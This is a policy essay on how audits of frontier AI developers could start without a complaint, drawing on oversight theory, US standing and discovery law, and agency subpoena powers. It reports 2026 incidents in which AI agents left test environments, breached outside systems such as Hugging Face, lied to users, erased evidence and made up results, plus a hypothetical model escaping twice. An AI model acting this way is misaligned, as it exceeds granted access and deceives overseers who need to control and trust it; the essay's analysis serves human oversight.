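# What should allow an audit of a frontier AI developer to begin when nobody has complained?

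## What can start an audit, and why might no complaint arrive?

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Because "most capable" is too vague for a statute, legislators usually set a threshold for training compute, the total amount of calculation used to produce a model. Some add a threshold for revenue or spending so that the heaviest duties don't fall on small firms.

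In an audit, an outside auditor checks a developer's models, records or practices against a stated standard, such as one set by a statute or by the developer's own published safety policy. The auditor, or "audit body", can be a public authority or a private firm acting under law. It may test what a model can do, read logs of what the model has done, or ask staff whether the company follows its own procedures.

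Much of what an auditor would want to examine happens out of public view. Companies deploy their newest models internally, and can do so without ever releasing them. In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do without human help, published its first Frontier Risk Report, which studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report largely concerns agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents were already doing significant engineering work inside these companies, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR concluded that assessing a whole company at intervals is a more promising way to find risks from misbehaving models than the current practice of assessing each model at its public release.

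The trigger of an audit is the fact or event that permits or requires it to begin, such as a complaint, an incident, a suspicion, a scheduled date or a random draw. Scope is what the audit may cover, and access is what the auditor may see and use. A law can be permissive about one of these and restrictive about the others. It might require an audit every year, for example, but let the auditor question the model only through the interface that customers use. The three were also separate in a summer 2026 inquiry that followed an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The trigger was OpenAI's agreement, the scope was mostly the week of 7 to 13 July, and the access included more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, as Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explain in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

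### Four ways to begin

A court acts when someone brings it a live dispute, meaning a current conflict between parties with opposed interests that a ruling can resolve. The claimant needs standing, which usually means that the defendant has harmed them. An audit might begin this way if a developer's AI agent damaged a firm's servers and the firm sued, asking the court to order an inspection. The court does nothing until such a claimant comes forward, even if there are alarming rumours about the developer.

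Competition and consumer authorities have more freedom. Their own-initiative powers mean they may open an inquiry without being asked, once they have some reason to think that a company has broken a rule. That reason can come from a complaint, a news story, a leaked memo or an odd pattern in published figures.

Bank supervisors do not need a reason of that kind. They examine banks they have no cause to distrust, either on a schedule or in order of risk, and they may keep staff permanently at the largest. An audit body could also select developers at random. All of these are routine examinations and imply no accusation.

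Finally, a company can invite an auditor in. METR's Frontier Risk Report and the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack both took place with consent. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's later proposal that companies log serious misbehaviour by their agents and investigate the worst cases in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. An incident would then trigger an investigation, but as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company decides which incidents are serious enough and which outside researchers to let in.

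Real regimes combine these approaches. For instance, where a state law requires developers to report certain incidents, a report can give an authority the suspicion it needs to open an inquiry. Still, when nobody has complained, a court cannot act. An investigator can act if suspicion arises from another source, a supervisor can act without suspicion, and an invited auditor can act if the company chooses.

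### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists have long asked whether an overseer should look for trouble or wait to hear of it. The usual terms for these two approaches come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which is about the United States Congress and the federal agencies to which it delegates much of its work. Critics had complained that Congress neglected to watch those agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress was watching them by a method the critics had overlooked.

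In "police patrol" oversight, the overseer examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures through which affected people can complain, and it acts when they do. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, distinguish the two by who does the work of acquiring knowledge: legislators do it themselves when they patrol, but with alarms they receive signals from parties who already have the knowledge.

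The core of the 1984 case for alarms is that they demand little of the overseer. Patrols take time that legislators could spend on other things, and Lupia and McCubbins add that close monitoring loses part of the benefit of delegating work to specialists. Under an alarm system, the affected parties do the watching at their own expense. Alarms also deter misconduct. An agency may behave well if it expects someone to complain, as Cameron and Gordon (2021) note when they retell the argument in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, so an alarm system may be working even when nobody complains.

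A complaint also directs overseers to a particular grievance, while a patrol has only its sample to go on. Wikisum's *McCubbins and Schwartz*, a set of old graduate-student notes and so a weak source, says the article makes the point that Congress states its goals loosely, so a breach is hard to recognise until somebody objects to it.

This argument is strong in the setting it was made for. A pensioner whose cheque does not arrive knows it within days, knows which agency to blame, and wants the mistake put right. Congress can also give the groups it wants to help easier access to an agency, as Bawn (1994) points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*.

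Most of the later argument has been about whether the person raising the alarm is telling the truth. Lupia and McCubbins observe that anyone who reports to an overseer has an opportunity to mislead it and may have a motive. In Bawn's summary of their model, an overseer can put more trust in a report if the sender had to give something up to make it, would be penalized for lying, or is known to want what the overseer wants. Cameron and Gordon call the people who raise alarms "sentinels" and list the ways they go wrong. A sentinel with extreme views may raise the alarm so often, and over such marginal matters, that the overseer stops listening. A sentinel with an interest may report selectively, as students do when they protest a grade that is too low but not one that is too high.

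That last problem is broader than it looks. Chicago Booth's *Inefficiency Is a Matter of Perspective* (2005) gives the example of a guilty suspect, who has no reason to point out that a police officer was wrong not to arrest him. When the person best placed to see an error also gains from it, no complaint comes, just as none would if everyone had behaved well.

In the AI case, an audit body takes the place of Congress and a developer takes the place of the agency. The worry about a sentinel's honesty assumes that the sentinel knows something. In Lupia and McCubbins's model, the sentinel is informed by definition, and the problem is whether to believe it. Bawn comes a little closer to the AI problem when she discusses their example of two interest groups. One is organised and expert, and learns the consequences of a proposal without effort. The other is unorganised and has to work to learn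 them, but it can still do so if it tries. When a model never leaves its developer's premises, an outsider may have nothing to investigate.

### What the possible complainants can see

Outsiders harmed by an AI agent have the strongest motive to complain, but they see only the damage to their own systems and may not know who caused it. A company that finds an intruder on its servers will suspect criminals or a foreign state before it suspects a safety test at an AI laboratory. An outsider whom an agent endangers but does not harm sees no sign of it.

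Customers see only the released product. OpenAI explained in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face incident that the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that it never meant to release and that only a small number of its staff used. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale, but the agents in the test ran it with fewer safeguards than customers get. OpenAI also stated that the incident had no effect on customers' data or on how its products worked. If so, a customer watching carefully throughout July would have had nothing to report. Even customers who see an agent overstep its permissions may not complain, because they may be pleased that it finished the job.

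Employees see far more than anyone else, but each sees only part of what happens. An engineer may notice one strange log entry without knowing that a colleague noticed another. Someone has to recognise that the pattern should be reported outside the company and be willing to risk their job on that judgement. Some AI agents make the pattern harder to recognise. METR rated each incident it plotted in its Frontier Risk Report for deceptiveness, which included lying to users and erasing evidence.

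Rival developers have limited evidence for a complaint about what a company does with a model in-house. They can read its published safety documents, test the products on sale and listen to gossip, but there is no public record of internal use. An election challenger, by contrast, can work from the incumbent's public voting record, and the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in 1993 that the challenger has perhaps the strongest incentive of anyone to expose an incumbent. A rival developer may also hesitate to start a fight over agents that escape from tests, given that METR found misbehaving agents at all the major developers. Cameron and Gordon, who build on Arnold's argument, are optimistic about challengers on the condition that voters can check an accusation with almost no effort, because otherwise the incumbent will dismiss it as fake. An audit body that has no power to look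 inside a company can't check a rival's tip about internal deployment in this way.

European law provides some formal channels for complaints about AI, and they may well bring in reports that would otherwise never come. But they only help people who already know something worth reporting. They may also skew what an overseer attends to. The abstract of *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* states the general result that regulatory decisions become biased and inconsistent when the information reaching the overseer is coarse compared with the complexity of the field. For example, if most complaints concern released chatbots, an audit body that relies on complaints will mostly audit released chatbots.

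### Who noticed in 2026

The year has produced enough incidents to check this reasoning against dates.

The intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems, which ran from 11 to 13 July, is the best documented case. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 700 agents took part, out of some 1,200 that were exchanging messages when they should have been working in isolation. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. It announced a security incident on 16 July, and it had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI understood its own part, as The Decoder reported. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

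OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected agent activity on its internal infrastructure that had no part in the chain of events at Hugging Face. While investigating on 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among some preserved files and called the company, which recognised two of them as credentials it had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that OpenAI's models were probably involved, and told the public on 21 July, ten days after the intrusion began.

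Counting only those ten days favors OpenAI, because its staff had seen earlier signs, which it also disclosed. Around 26 May, an internal team observed an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They shut it down and the next day told JFrog, the company that makes the software, about the flaw they had found in it. Testing resumed on 7 July. In its account of those six weeks, OpenAI mentions no other notice to an outsider and concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

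The fire alarm worked in that Hugging Face, an injured party with its own security staff, discovered the harm within days and made it public. But it worked late, and only because there was harm. Without Hugging Face, there would have been only a series of internal alerts, starting in May, which the company handled as technical faults.

The second case moved more slowly. On 18 June an OpenAI system gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the event. There is no indication in these dates that the government had raised an alarm itself, though a public health insurer is about as well-resourced as an outsider is likely to be.

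Anthropic made its disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. Its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's report of the announcement. The public learned of the earliest of those tests three to four months later, again from the developer.

METR's Frontier Risk Report covers more ground than any of these. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by leaving test environments or making up results. METR drew them from published company documents, incidents that companies reported to it privately, and cheating that it caught in its own tests. None came from an outsider's complaint. METR could receive the private reports and run the tests because four companies had agreed to take part. The public learned of the incidents in May, when the report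 came out.

These incidents can also be read in a more reassuring way, as evidence that developers monitor themselves reasonably well and that an audit body could reasonably wait for their reports. Every one of the incidents became known. Hugging Face reported its own. OpenAI and Anthropic published facts that embarrassed them, and OpenAI then let outside researchers study the transcripts. METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although the systems varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. It also judged that agents could not yet hide a large unauthorised operation from a company that was actively investigating.

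The record contains only what somebody chose to disclose, so it cannot show how many incidents were never disclosed, and a tally of reported cases will always make reporting look normal. Lupia and McCubbins point out that the agent under supervision is likely to have the information an overseer wants and may be reluctant to share it. METR's judgement about hiding also concerned an active investigation, which somebody has to decide to start. On 27 June the people on duty at OpenAI received an alert, looked into it, and let the run continue.

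Judging by the dates alone, complaints from injured outsiders seem useful for starting an audit after an incident has visibly harmed a competent victim, but poor for starting one any earlier. Disclosure by the developer covers more, but the developer chooses when to disclose.

### A case with no complainant

Suppose a frontier developer has trained a model it has not released and may never release. Its engineers use the model every day to write code and run experiments. Twice in the past two months, the model has left its test environment and reached systems it had no permission to use. Both times, staff noticed within about a day, shut down the run and fixed the fault. The model damaged nothing and took nobody's data, and no outside company has found an intruder on its servers.

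The company has told nobody about the two escapes. Its managers regard them as solved engineering problems, and they may be right. Customers have never used the model, and rivals do not know it exists. A few employees know about one escape, fewer know about both, and none of them has gone to a regulator or a journalist. The evidence is in the company's server logs and those few engineers' memories, and nobody outside the company has any reason yet to ask for either.

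## What could an audit body do if it had to wait for a live dispute, as a court does?

A federal court in the United States could do nothing about the developer whose unreleased model escaped twice, because nobody has sued. This limit and others like it come from Article III of the Constitution, which governs the federal courts. An audit body need not work under them, because Congress can give an agency wider powers. The limits are still worth examining one by one, because judges had a reason for each, and because a court with a case before it can make a company hand over files that it would never show to an auditor it had invited.

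### Injury, cause and remedy

Article III of the U.S. Constitution gives federal courts power over "cases" and "controversies". Judges read those words as requiring standing, and they usually take the test for it from the Supreme Court's decision in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). Federal law required agencies to consult the Department of the Interior before doing anything that might harm an endangered species. The department decided that this duty did not apply to actions abroad, and a conservation group sued. Two of its members had been to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the habitats of endangered animals and hoped to return, but neither had made plans to. The Court held that this hope was not enough for standing.

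A plaintiff must show a concrete, personal injury that is present or imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a favourable ruling is likely to remedy it. The injury requirement keeps courts from hearing complaints from people whose only grievance is that someone is breaking the law. The Court regards such complaints as a matter for elected officials. The causation requirement protects defendants from answering for other people's acts. The remedy requirement, called redressability, keeps judges from issuing rulings that would not help the plaintiff.

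The U.S. Supreme Court also put the burden of proving all this on the plaintiff, and noted that standing is particularly hard to show when the plaintiff is challenging the government's regulation of someone else, or its failure to regulate them. An activist who sued a regulator for never inspecting an AI developer would face this difficulty.

Congress can't remove this obstacle by giving everyone the right to sue. The Endangered Species Act let "any person" bring a case, but the Supreme Court still required plaintiffs to show a concrete and imminent injury. A federal statute that let any citizen sue a developer for ignoring its own safety policy would face the same requirement in federal court. State courts follow their own constitutions, and some have looser requirements.

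In the hypothetical case, neither the customers nor the rivals have lost anything. The best candidate to bring a dispute is the owner of a system that the model entered, who might have a claim for the intrusion even though nothing broke. If that owner is outside the developer, they do not know that the intrusion happened.

### When the injury is a risk

Most of what a safety auditor cares about is harm that hasn't happened yet, and this is where standing doctrine fits auditing worst.

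The leading case is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided by five votes to four in 2013. A 2008 law let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers who often spoke to likely targets sued, but because the programme was secret, they could not prove that anyone had listened to them. They argued that interception was reasonably likely and that they were already paying for precautions such as flying abroad to talk in person. The majority held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" and that people can't create standing to sue by spending money to avoid something they fear.

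During the argument, somebody proposed that the government could tell a judge in private whether it had monitored these plaintiffs. The majority rejected the idea because the plaintiffs had to prove their standing, and the government did not have to disprove it by revealing whom it watched. The majority also held that the plaintiffs could not sue merely because otherwise nobody might ever be able to.

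A few months later Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked documents about the agency's work. One was a court order that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records under a different programme, which had been running for years. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so the leak gave it a fact to plead. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that it had standing and that the programme went beyond what Congress had authorised.

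*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) is even closer to the case of the two escapes. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people in a class action as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to lenders and other businesses. The Supreme Court let those people recover damages and turned away the other 6,332, whose files had stayed inside the company. Justice Kavanaugh compared such a file to an insulting letter that its author leaves in a desk drawer. A model that escapes, touches nothing and is contained again within a day looks a lot like that letter.

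The Court did allow a person who faces a sufficiently imminent and substantial risk to ask for an order to prevent the harm, even without a claim for damages. So a firm might be able to sue if it could show that this model was likely to escape again and likely to land on the firm's servers, but it would need the developer's logs to show that.

The worry behind these decisions is sensible. Everyone is at some risk from almost everything, and a judge who accepted any risk as an injury would have to hear every case. But a safety regime exists to deal with risk before it turns into injury, so the rule would exclude the cases an audit body would most want to see.

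### Too early and too late

Standing concerns who may sue. Three related rules concern when a suit may proceed and what a court may decide.

A claim isn't ripe for a court to decide if it depends on events that may never occur. Judges use this rule to avoid wasted work and to make sure they have real facts to decide on. A claim becomes moot if the dispute ends before judgment, since a ruling would change nothing between the parties. Defendants could exploit this by stopping when sued and starting again after dismissal, so a defendant who stops voluntarily must show that the conduct can't reasonably be expected to recur.

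That last exception would not help anyone sue the hypothetical developer. Its staff fixed both faults before any suit, and a plaintiff who sues over something already finished has to show a new threat to get an order about the future. Los Angeles police officers choked Adolph Lyons during a traffic stop, and in 1983 the Supreme Court held that he could pursue damages but could not seek an order against chokeholds, because he couldn't show that officers were likely to choke him again. Someone seeking an order against the developer would have the same problem, because the model's two escapes are over and a third may never happen.

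The third rule bars judges from giving advisory opinions. It dates from 1793, when the justices declined to answer a list of legal questions that Thomas Jefferson had sent them on behalf of President Washington. The rule keeps judges from becoming the government's legal advisers and from settling abstract questions that might look different in a dispute between real people. The question an audit is meant to answer, "Is this company managing its internal models safely?", is advisory in this sense.

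### From a complaint to the evidence

Even if a plaintiff with standing comes forward, it still has to obtain the evidence through what American lawyers call discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant material to the other.

The plaintiff starts with a written complaint, which since 2007 has had to state facts that make the claim plausible. Before then, it was enough for the claim to be conceivable. The Supreme Court set the new standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, in which consumers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing not to compete. The consumers could point out that each company stayed out of the others' territory, but they had no direct evidence of an agreement. The Court dismissed the case because the companies would be expected to behave the same way if each had decided separately that competing wouldn't be profitable. In *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the Court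 confirmed that the standard applies to federal civil cases in general. A judge sets aside sentences that only assert a legal conclusion and considers whether the rest plausibly suggests a breach.

The Court's main reason was that discovery can cost millions of dollars, so a plaintiff with a weak claim could otherwise pressure a defendant into settling just to avoid the expense. Judges can allow discovery while they consider a motion to dismiss, but if they grant it, discovery ends with the case.

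This rule becomes circular when the defendant company holds the facts, because the plaintiff needs discovery to get the facts that would justify discovery. Courts have softened the rule a little. In *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), the federal appeals court in New York allowed a plaintiff to plead "upon information and belief" where the defendant holds the facts. The plaintiff still needs some information that makes the accusation plausible. A dated log entry from one engineer would be enough, but someone who had heard only that "a lab's agents keep getting out" could not name the model, the date or the system it reached, and a judge could easily suppose that the rumour was about a planned test.

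Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure limits discovery to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. In judging proportion, courts weigh the burden against the likely benefit, along with the importance of the issues, the money at stake and the parties' relative access to the information, a factor that favours outsiders. Within those limits, a party has strong tools. It can demand documents, question employees under oath, require the company to send a prepared witness to speak for it, and ask to test or sample the company's electronic data.

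A company doesn't have to suspend its routine deletion of records until it expects a lawsuit, and managers who regard two escapes as solved engineering problems have no reason to expect a lawsuit. By the time an injured party appears, the company may have lawfully deleted the logs needed to explain what happened.

### Twenty million conversations

The copyright suit that The New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 is a good test of how deep discovery into an AI company can go. The Times did not need a leak because ChatGPT was on public sale, and it attached examples of the chatbot reproducing Times articles to its complaint. Smith reports in *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim* that Judge Sidney Stein refused to dismiss a related class action over ChatGPT's outputs in October 2025. In both suits, the plaintiffs could collect their opening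 evidence by using the product.

The Times and other publishers then wanted to know how often ChatGPT did this for ordinary users, so they needed to read logs of users' conversations, of which OpenAI kept tens of billions. The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion, later asked the court for 120 million, and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million, from which OpenAI would remove identifying details. In October 2025 the two sides disagreed about what the offer had meant. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' work.

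OpenAI (2025) made a serious argument in its objection to the court. By the publishers' own estimate, only 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million conversations, or 0.001% to 0.006%, were likely to be relevant to their request. The rest belonged to people who had nothing to do with the case, had no lawyer representing them in it, and had used ChatGPT for things like love letters, immigration questions and personal finances.

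Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, who supervises discovery in the case, ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample on 7 November 2025. She cited a similar case in California, in which a judge had directed Anthropic to give music publishers an entire sample of five million records. Judge Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), he found that three safeguards were enough to protect users: the cut from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a standing order that restricts what the parties may do with each other's evidence. He also found that conversations with no copied text could still matter, because they bore on OpenAI's defence that its use of the articles was fair, and that judges did not have to choose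 the least burdensome form of discovery.

According to the same commentary, if the company under examination controls the search tool and the matching rules, the other side can't check whether the results are complete. Auditors should keep this in mind when a company offers to run the search itself and send what it finds. That arrangement saves effort and protects privacy, but it leaves the company in charge of the evidence.

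The dispute continued after the publishers won the order. In a motion for sanctions filed on 9 July, they say that OpenAI delivered the sample in December 2025 with more than 19 billion redactions and that Judge Wang called it "unusable" (News Plaintiffs, 2026). OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions on 22 January 2026, about twenty months after the publishers first asked for logs. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, which date from before the company installed a filter against reciting protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She also ordered the company to hand over parts of its president Greg Brockman's private journal. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows these lawsuits, quotes her finding that OpenAI had not properly prepared the witness it sent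 to testify about its data.

The most serious accusation is in the sanctions motion, where the publishers allege that OpenAI told the court for two years that it could not search its training data or chat logs for their articles, when it had built and used tools to do so. They also accuse it of deleting billions of conversations that it had a duty to keep. OpenAI denies misrepresenting its abilities or violating the order to preserve evidence, according to Moreno (2026) in *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the motion yet. The main question, whether the copying was lawful, is also open. On 2 November both sides were still waiting for a decision, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The Standard's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft*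 (2026) gives 2027 as the likely date.

So discovery can reach very deep into an AI company, but only for records that bear on the dispute. The publishers won customers' chats and a founder's diary because those bore on copyright. If they had asked for records of test agents that broke out of their environments, Rule 26 would almost certainly have stopped them, however important the records were to everyone else. The publishers also had the money for a long fight, which a small firm with a damaged server would not have had. By their own count, their request for sanctions came after at least fourteen motions, eleven hearings and six settlement conferences.

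### What the adversarial process does well

I think an audit body can still learn a good deal from courts. An adversarial process has merits that are hard to reproduce in an audit without a complainant.

The most valuable thing a live dispute provides is an opponent. When OpenAI said it could not readily search its logs, the other side had every reason to doubt it and made the company's witness answer a second round of questions. Whether or not OpenAI's statements turn out to be right, a visiting auditor who depended on the company's goodwill might have accepted them and moved on. A dispute also protects the company, because its lawyers can challenge a weak expert report before anyone acts on it.

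A court also leaves the choice of target to the plaintiff and assigns the case to a judge. This makes it harder for a government to use the process against a developer it dislikes, or to spare one it favours. A regulator that picks its own targets needs some other protection against both abuses.

Court orders are also binding, whereas METR's examination of four developers depended on their consent. A party that defies a discovery order risks paying the other side's costs, losing the right to use evidence, or having the judge tell the jury to treat a disputed fact as proven.

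Much of the evidence also becomes public. In September 2026 the court unsealed internal messages in the Times case. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* quotes one in which the head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers faced an "existential threat" from OpenAI's products. But key testimony is blacked out in the public copy of the sanctions motion, and parties who settle can keep most of what they found to themselves. A plaintiff has no duty to the public, so it may drop the case for a good enough offer, even on the day before the most important witness testifies.

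### Courts built differently

Other courts, and sometimes American ones, relax the American limits, and an audit body could adopt the same changes. Some would only let more people complain, but in the hypothetical case the body needs a way to start without an injured party and a way to get the logs without already knowing what is in them.

In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), a group of voters wanted the Federal Election Commission to treat a pro-Israel lobbying organisation as a political committee, which would have forced the organisation to publish its donors and spending. The commission refused. The Supreme Court let the voters sue because they lacked information that, on their reading of the statute, the law entitled them to. The Court considered this a concrete injury, which lawyers call informational injury, even though millions of other voters shared it. The Court has since become stricter,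 and in *TransUnion* it expected plaintiffs to show that missing information had harmed them in some further way.

A legislature could use this idea by requiring developers to publish what happens during internal deployment. If the law required a report only after an escape, outsiders could not tell whether silence meant that nothing had escaped or that the company was hiding an escape. If a report were due every quarter, whatever had happened, a missing one would at least be obvious, but a false report of "no incidents" would look the same as a true one. Informational injury would let more people complain, and a regular reporting duty would give them something to complain about, but neither would give anyone access to the logs to check the reports.

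In Germany, the federal government, a state government or a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the national parliament, may ask the Federal Constitutional Court whether a statute is compatible with the constitution, even if the statute has harmed nobody. This procedure, called abstract review, excludes the general public by listing who may apply. An audit law could similarly let a minister, or a quarter of a legislature, refer a developer for examination, so that an audit could begin without a dispute. They would have less evidence to go on than applicants in Germany, who can read the statute before applying, because a developer's internal conduct isn't public.

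Advisory opinions help less. Canada's government can put questions to its Supreme Court, as it did in the 1990s about whether Quebec could secede on its own. An audit body that gave advisory opinions could help a careful developer by telling it in advance whether a planned use of an unreleased model would meet the required standard. But whoever asks the question supplies the facts, and the managers in the hypothetical case don't see anything to ask about.

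English courts can order disclosure before a lawsuit begins. One such order, the *Norwich Pharmacal* order, is named after a company that held a patent on a chemical for animal feed. The company knew that somebody was importing the chemical without a licence but not who, and in 1973 the House of Lords ordered the customs authorities to disclose the importers' names. The applicant must show at least an arguable wrong, a need for the information, and that the holder was mixed up in the wrong, even innocently. A company that found an unknown AI agent on its servers could use such an order to make a cloud provider name the customer behind it. This would have been useful to Hugging Face in July if OpenAI had not called first. But victims can't apply for an order if they don't know that anything happened.

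Texas goes further. Under Rule 202 of its civil procedure, a person may ask a court for permission to question a witness under oath to investigate a potential claim before suing anyone. The judge must find that the likely benefit outweighs the burden. This avoids the circular problem that *Twombly* creates, because a person can question a witness before having the facts needed to sue. But the Texas Supreme Court held in *In re DePinho* (2016) that nobody may use the rule to investigate a claim that isn't yet ripe. A worried neighbour of the hypothetical developer would therefore fail in Texas for the same reason as in federal court.

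The German and Texan rules would work better together. A law could name a public official who can act without any injury, as in Germany, and let that official question engineers and read logs before making an accusation, as in Texas. The official could then investigate the two escapes, provided that something pointed to this developer in particular. This would no longer be much like a court, but American agencies already work this way, routinely issuing subpoenas to companies they have not sued.

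## How much suspicion does an investigator need?

An American agency needs very little suspicion, and sometimes none, to demand a company's records. The law was stricter in 1924, when the Supreme Court held agencies to much the same rule as a plaintiff in court, but the Court had abandoned that rule by 1950.

### The end of "no fishing expeditions"

In 1921 the Senate asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, to investigate the tobacco trade. The FTC also had complaints that manufacturers were controlling resale prices. It demanded to see every letter and telegram exchanged between the American Tobacco Company and its wholesale customers in 1921. The company refused, and in 1924 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with it.

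Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes did not believe that Congress had meant to authorise "fishing expeditions into private papers". An agency, he wrote, had to show some reason to think that the documents it wanted contained evidence. The law review article *Administrative Power of Investigation* (1947) notes that he spoke for a unanimous Court. But the ruling was narrower than this language suggests, because Holmes was interpreting a statute and left open what would happen if Congress granted such a power explicitly. He was also objecting to the breadth of the demand, which he would have refused even if sworn evidence had prompted the inquiry.

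The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 explicitly let a federal administrator inspect records and question employees to find out whether anyone was breaking the rules on wages and hours. Two newspaper publishers refused his subpoenas, arguing that a court first had to decide whether the Act covered them. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the agency does not need a charge before it starts investigating, because the purpose of the investigation is to find evidence for one. It is enough that Congress authorised the investigation and that the documents are relevant to it.

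The Court stressed that nobody had entered the publishers' offices. The publishers had received a written demand, which they could contest before a judge. The justices also recognized that an investigation can itself be a punishment, and warned that an officious one can be so expensive that it "eats up men's substance".

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), which is still the leading case. The FTC had ordered twenty salt producers and their trade association to stop certain pricing practices, and a court had backed the order. The companies filed reports to show that they were complying. After about four years of silence, the FTC asked for new and much more detailed reports. It had no evidence that anyone had resumed the banned practices. Morton and one other company refused, calling the request a fishing expedition.

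Justice Robert Jackson assumed for the sake of argument that the demand for information was a fishing expedition, and upheld it anyway. He explained that courts may not go fishing because the Constitution limits them to cases and controversies, but an agency's power to inquire does not come from the courts. He compared the agency to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears evidence in secret and decides whether to bring criminal charges. A grand jury can investigate because it suspects that the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it ..."

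An agency's demand must still satisfy three conditions under *Morton Salt*:

- The inquiry is within the agency's authority.
- The demand is not too indefinite.
- The information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

These conditions govern what an agency may ask about and how precisely it must ask, but none of them mentions suspicion. A company that finds a demand excessive must also try to negotiate with the agency before it complains to a judge, and Morton had not tried to negotiate.

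*Morton Salt* was an easier case than the opinion's language suggests, because both companies were already under an order, and a past violation is a fair reason to check again. But in *United States v. Powell* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to a Pennsylvania laundry with no such record. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, had already examined the laundry's returns for 1958 and 1959. The three-year limit for reopening them had passed, so the IRS could do so only if there had been fraud. When it summoned the records again, the laundry's president asked what made it suspect fraud, and the IRS refused to tell him. The Court held that the IRS did not have to explain its suspicion.

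To enforce a tax summons, the IRS must show that it has a legitimate purpose, that the material may be relevant to it, that it does not already have the material, and that it has followed the required steps. The Court reasoned that if the IRS had to prove its suspicion first, it would have to litigate the very subject it wanted to investigate. The Court spared the government this circular requirement, which private plaintiffs still face under *Twombly*. A taxpayer can still defeat a summons, but must prove that its purpose is improper, such as harassment or pressure to settle another dispute. Three justices dissented, arguing that once the time limit had passed, a judge should check that the IRS was not acting on a whim.

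### From a resolution to a court order

The FTC's main tool in consumer cases is the civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for documents, written answers, physical items or testimony. Journalists usually call it a subpoena, although the FTC cannot use ordinary subpoenas to investigate unfair or deceptive practices.

The FTC can easily start an investigation. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inquiries; Investigations; Compulsory Processes* (2024), it can act on a request from the President or Congress, a referral from a court, a complaint from the public, or its own initiative. Its senior staff can open most inquiries themselves, but they cannot compel anyone to answer. Before anyone can be compelled, the commissioners must pass a resolution that authorises compulsory requests on the subject, and one commissioner must personally sign each demand. A resolution can be very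 broad, like the one the commissioners approved in November 2023, which covers investigations of AI products and services in general for ten years.

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* requires the FTC to have "reason to believe" that the recipient of a demand may have information relevant to a violation. The FTC does not need reason to believe that the recipient committed the violation, so it can send a demand to a cloud provider, an outside tester or a former employee. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation, name the law that the conduct may violate, and identify each class of documents clearly enough for the recipient to find them.

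The FTC keeps most investigations secret. According to a 2017 article in Antitrust magazine, most targets in consumer cases first learn of an investigation when they receive a demand or a letter asking for information. The same article warns companies that FTC staff tend to trust ordinary business records more than what a company tells them in person. In an AI case, those records would include server logs and engineers' messages.

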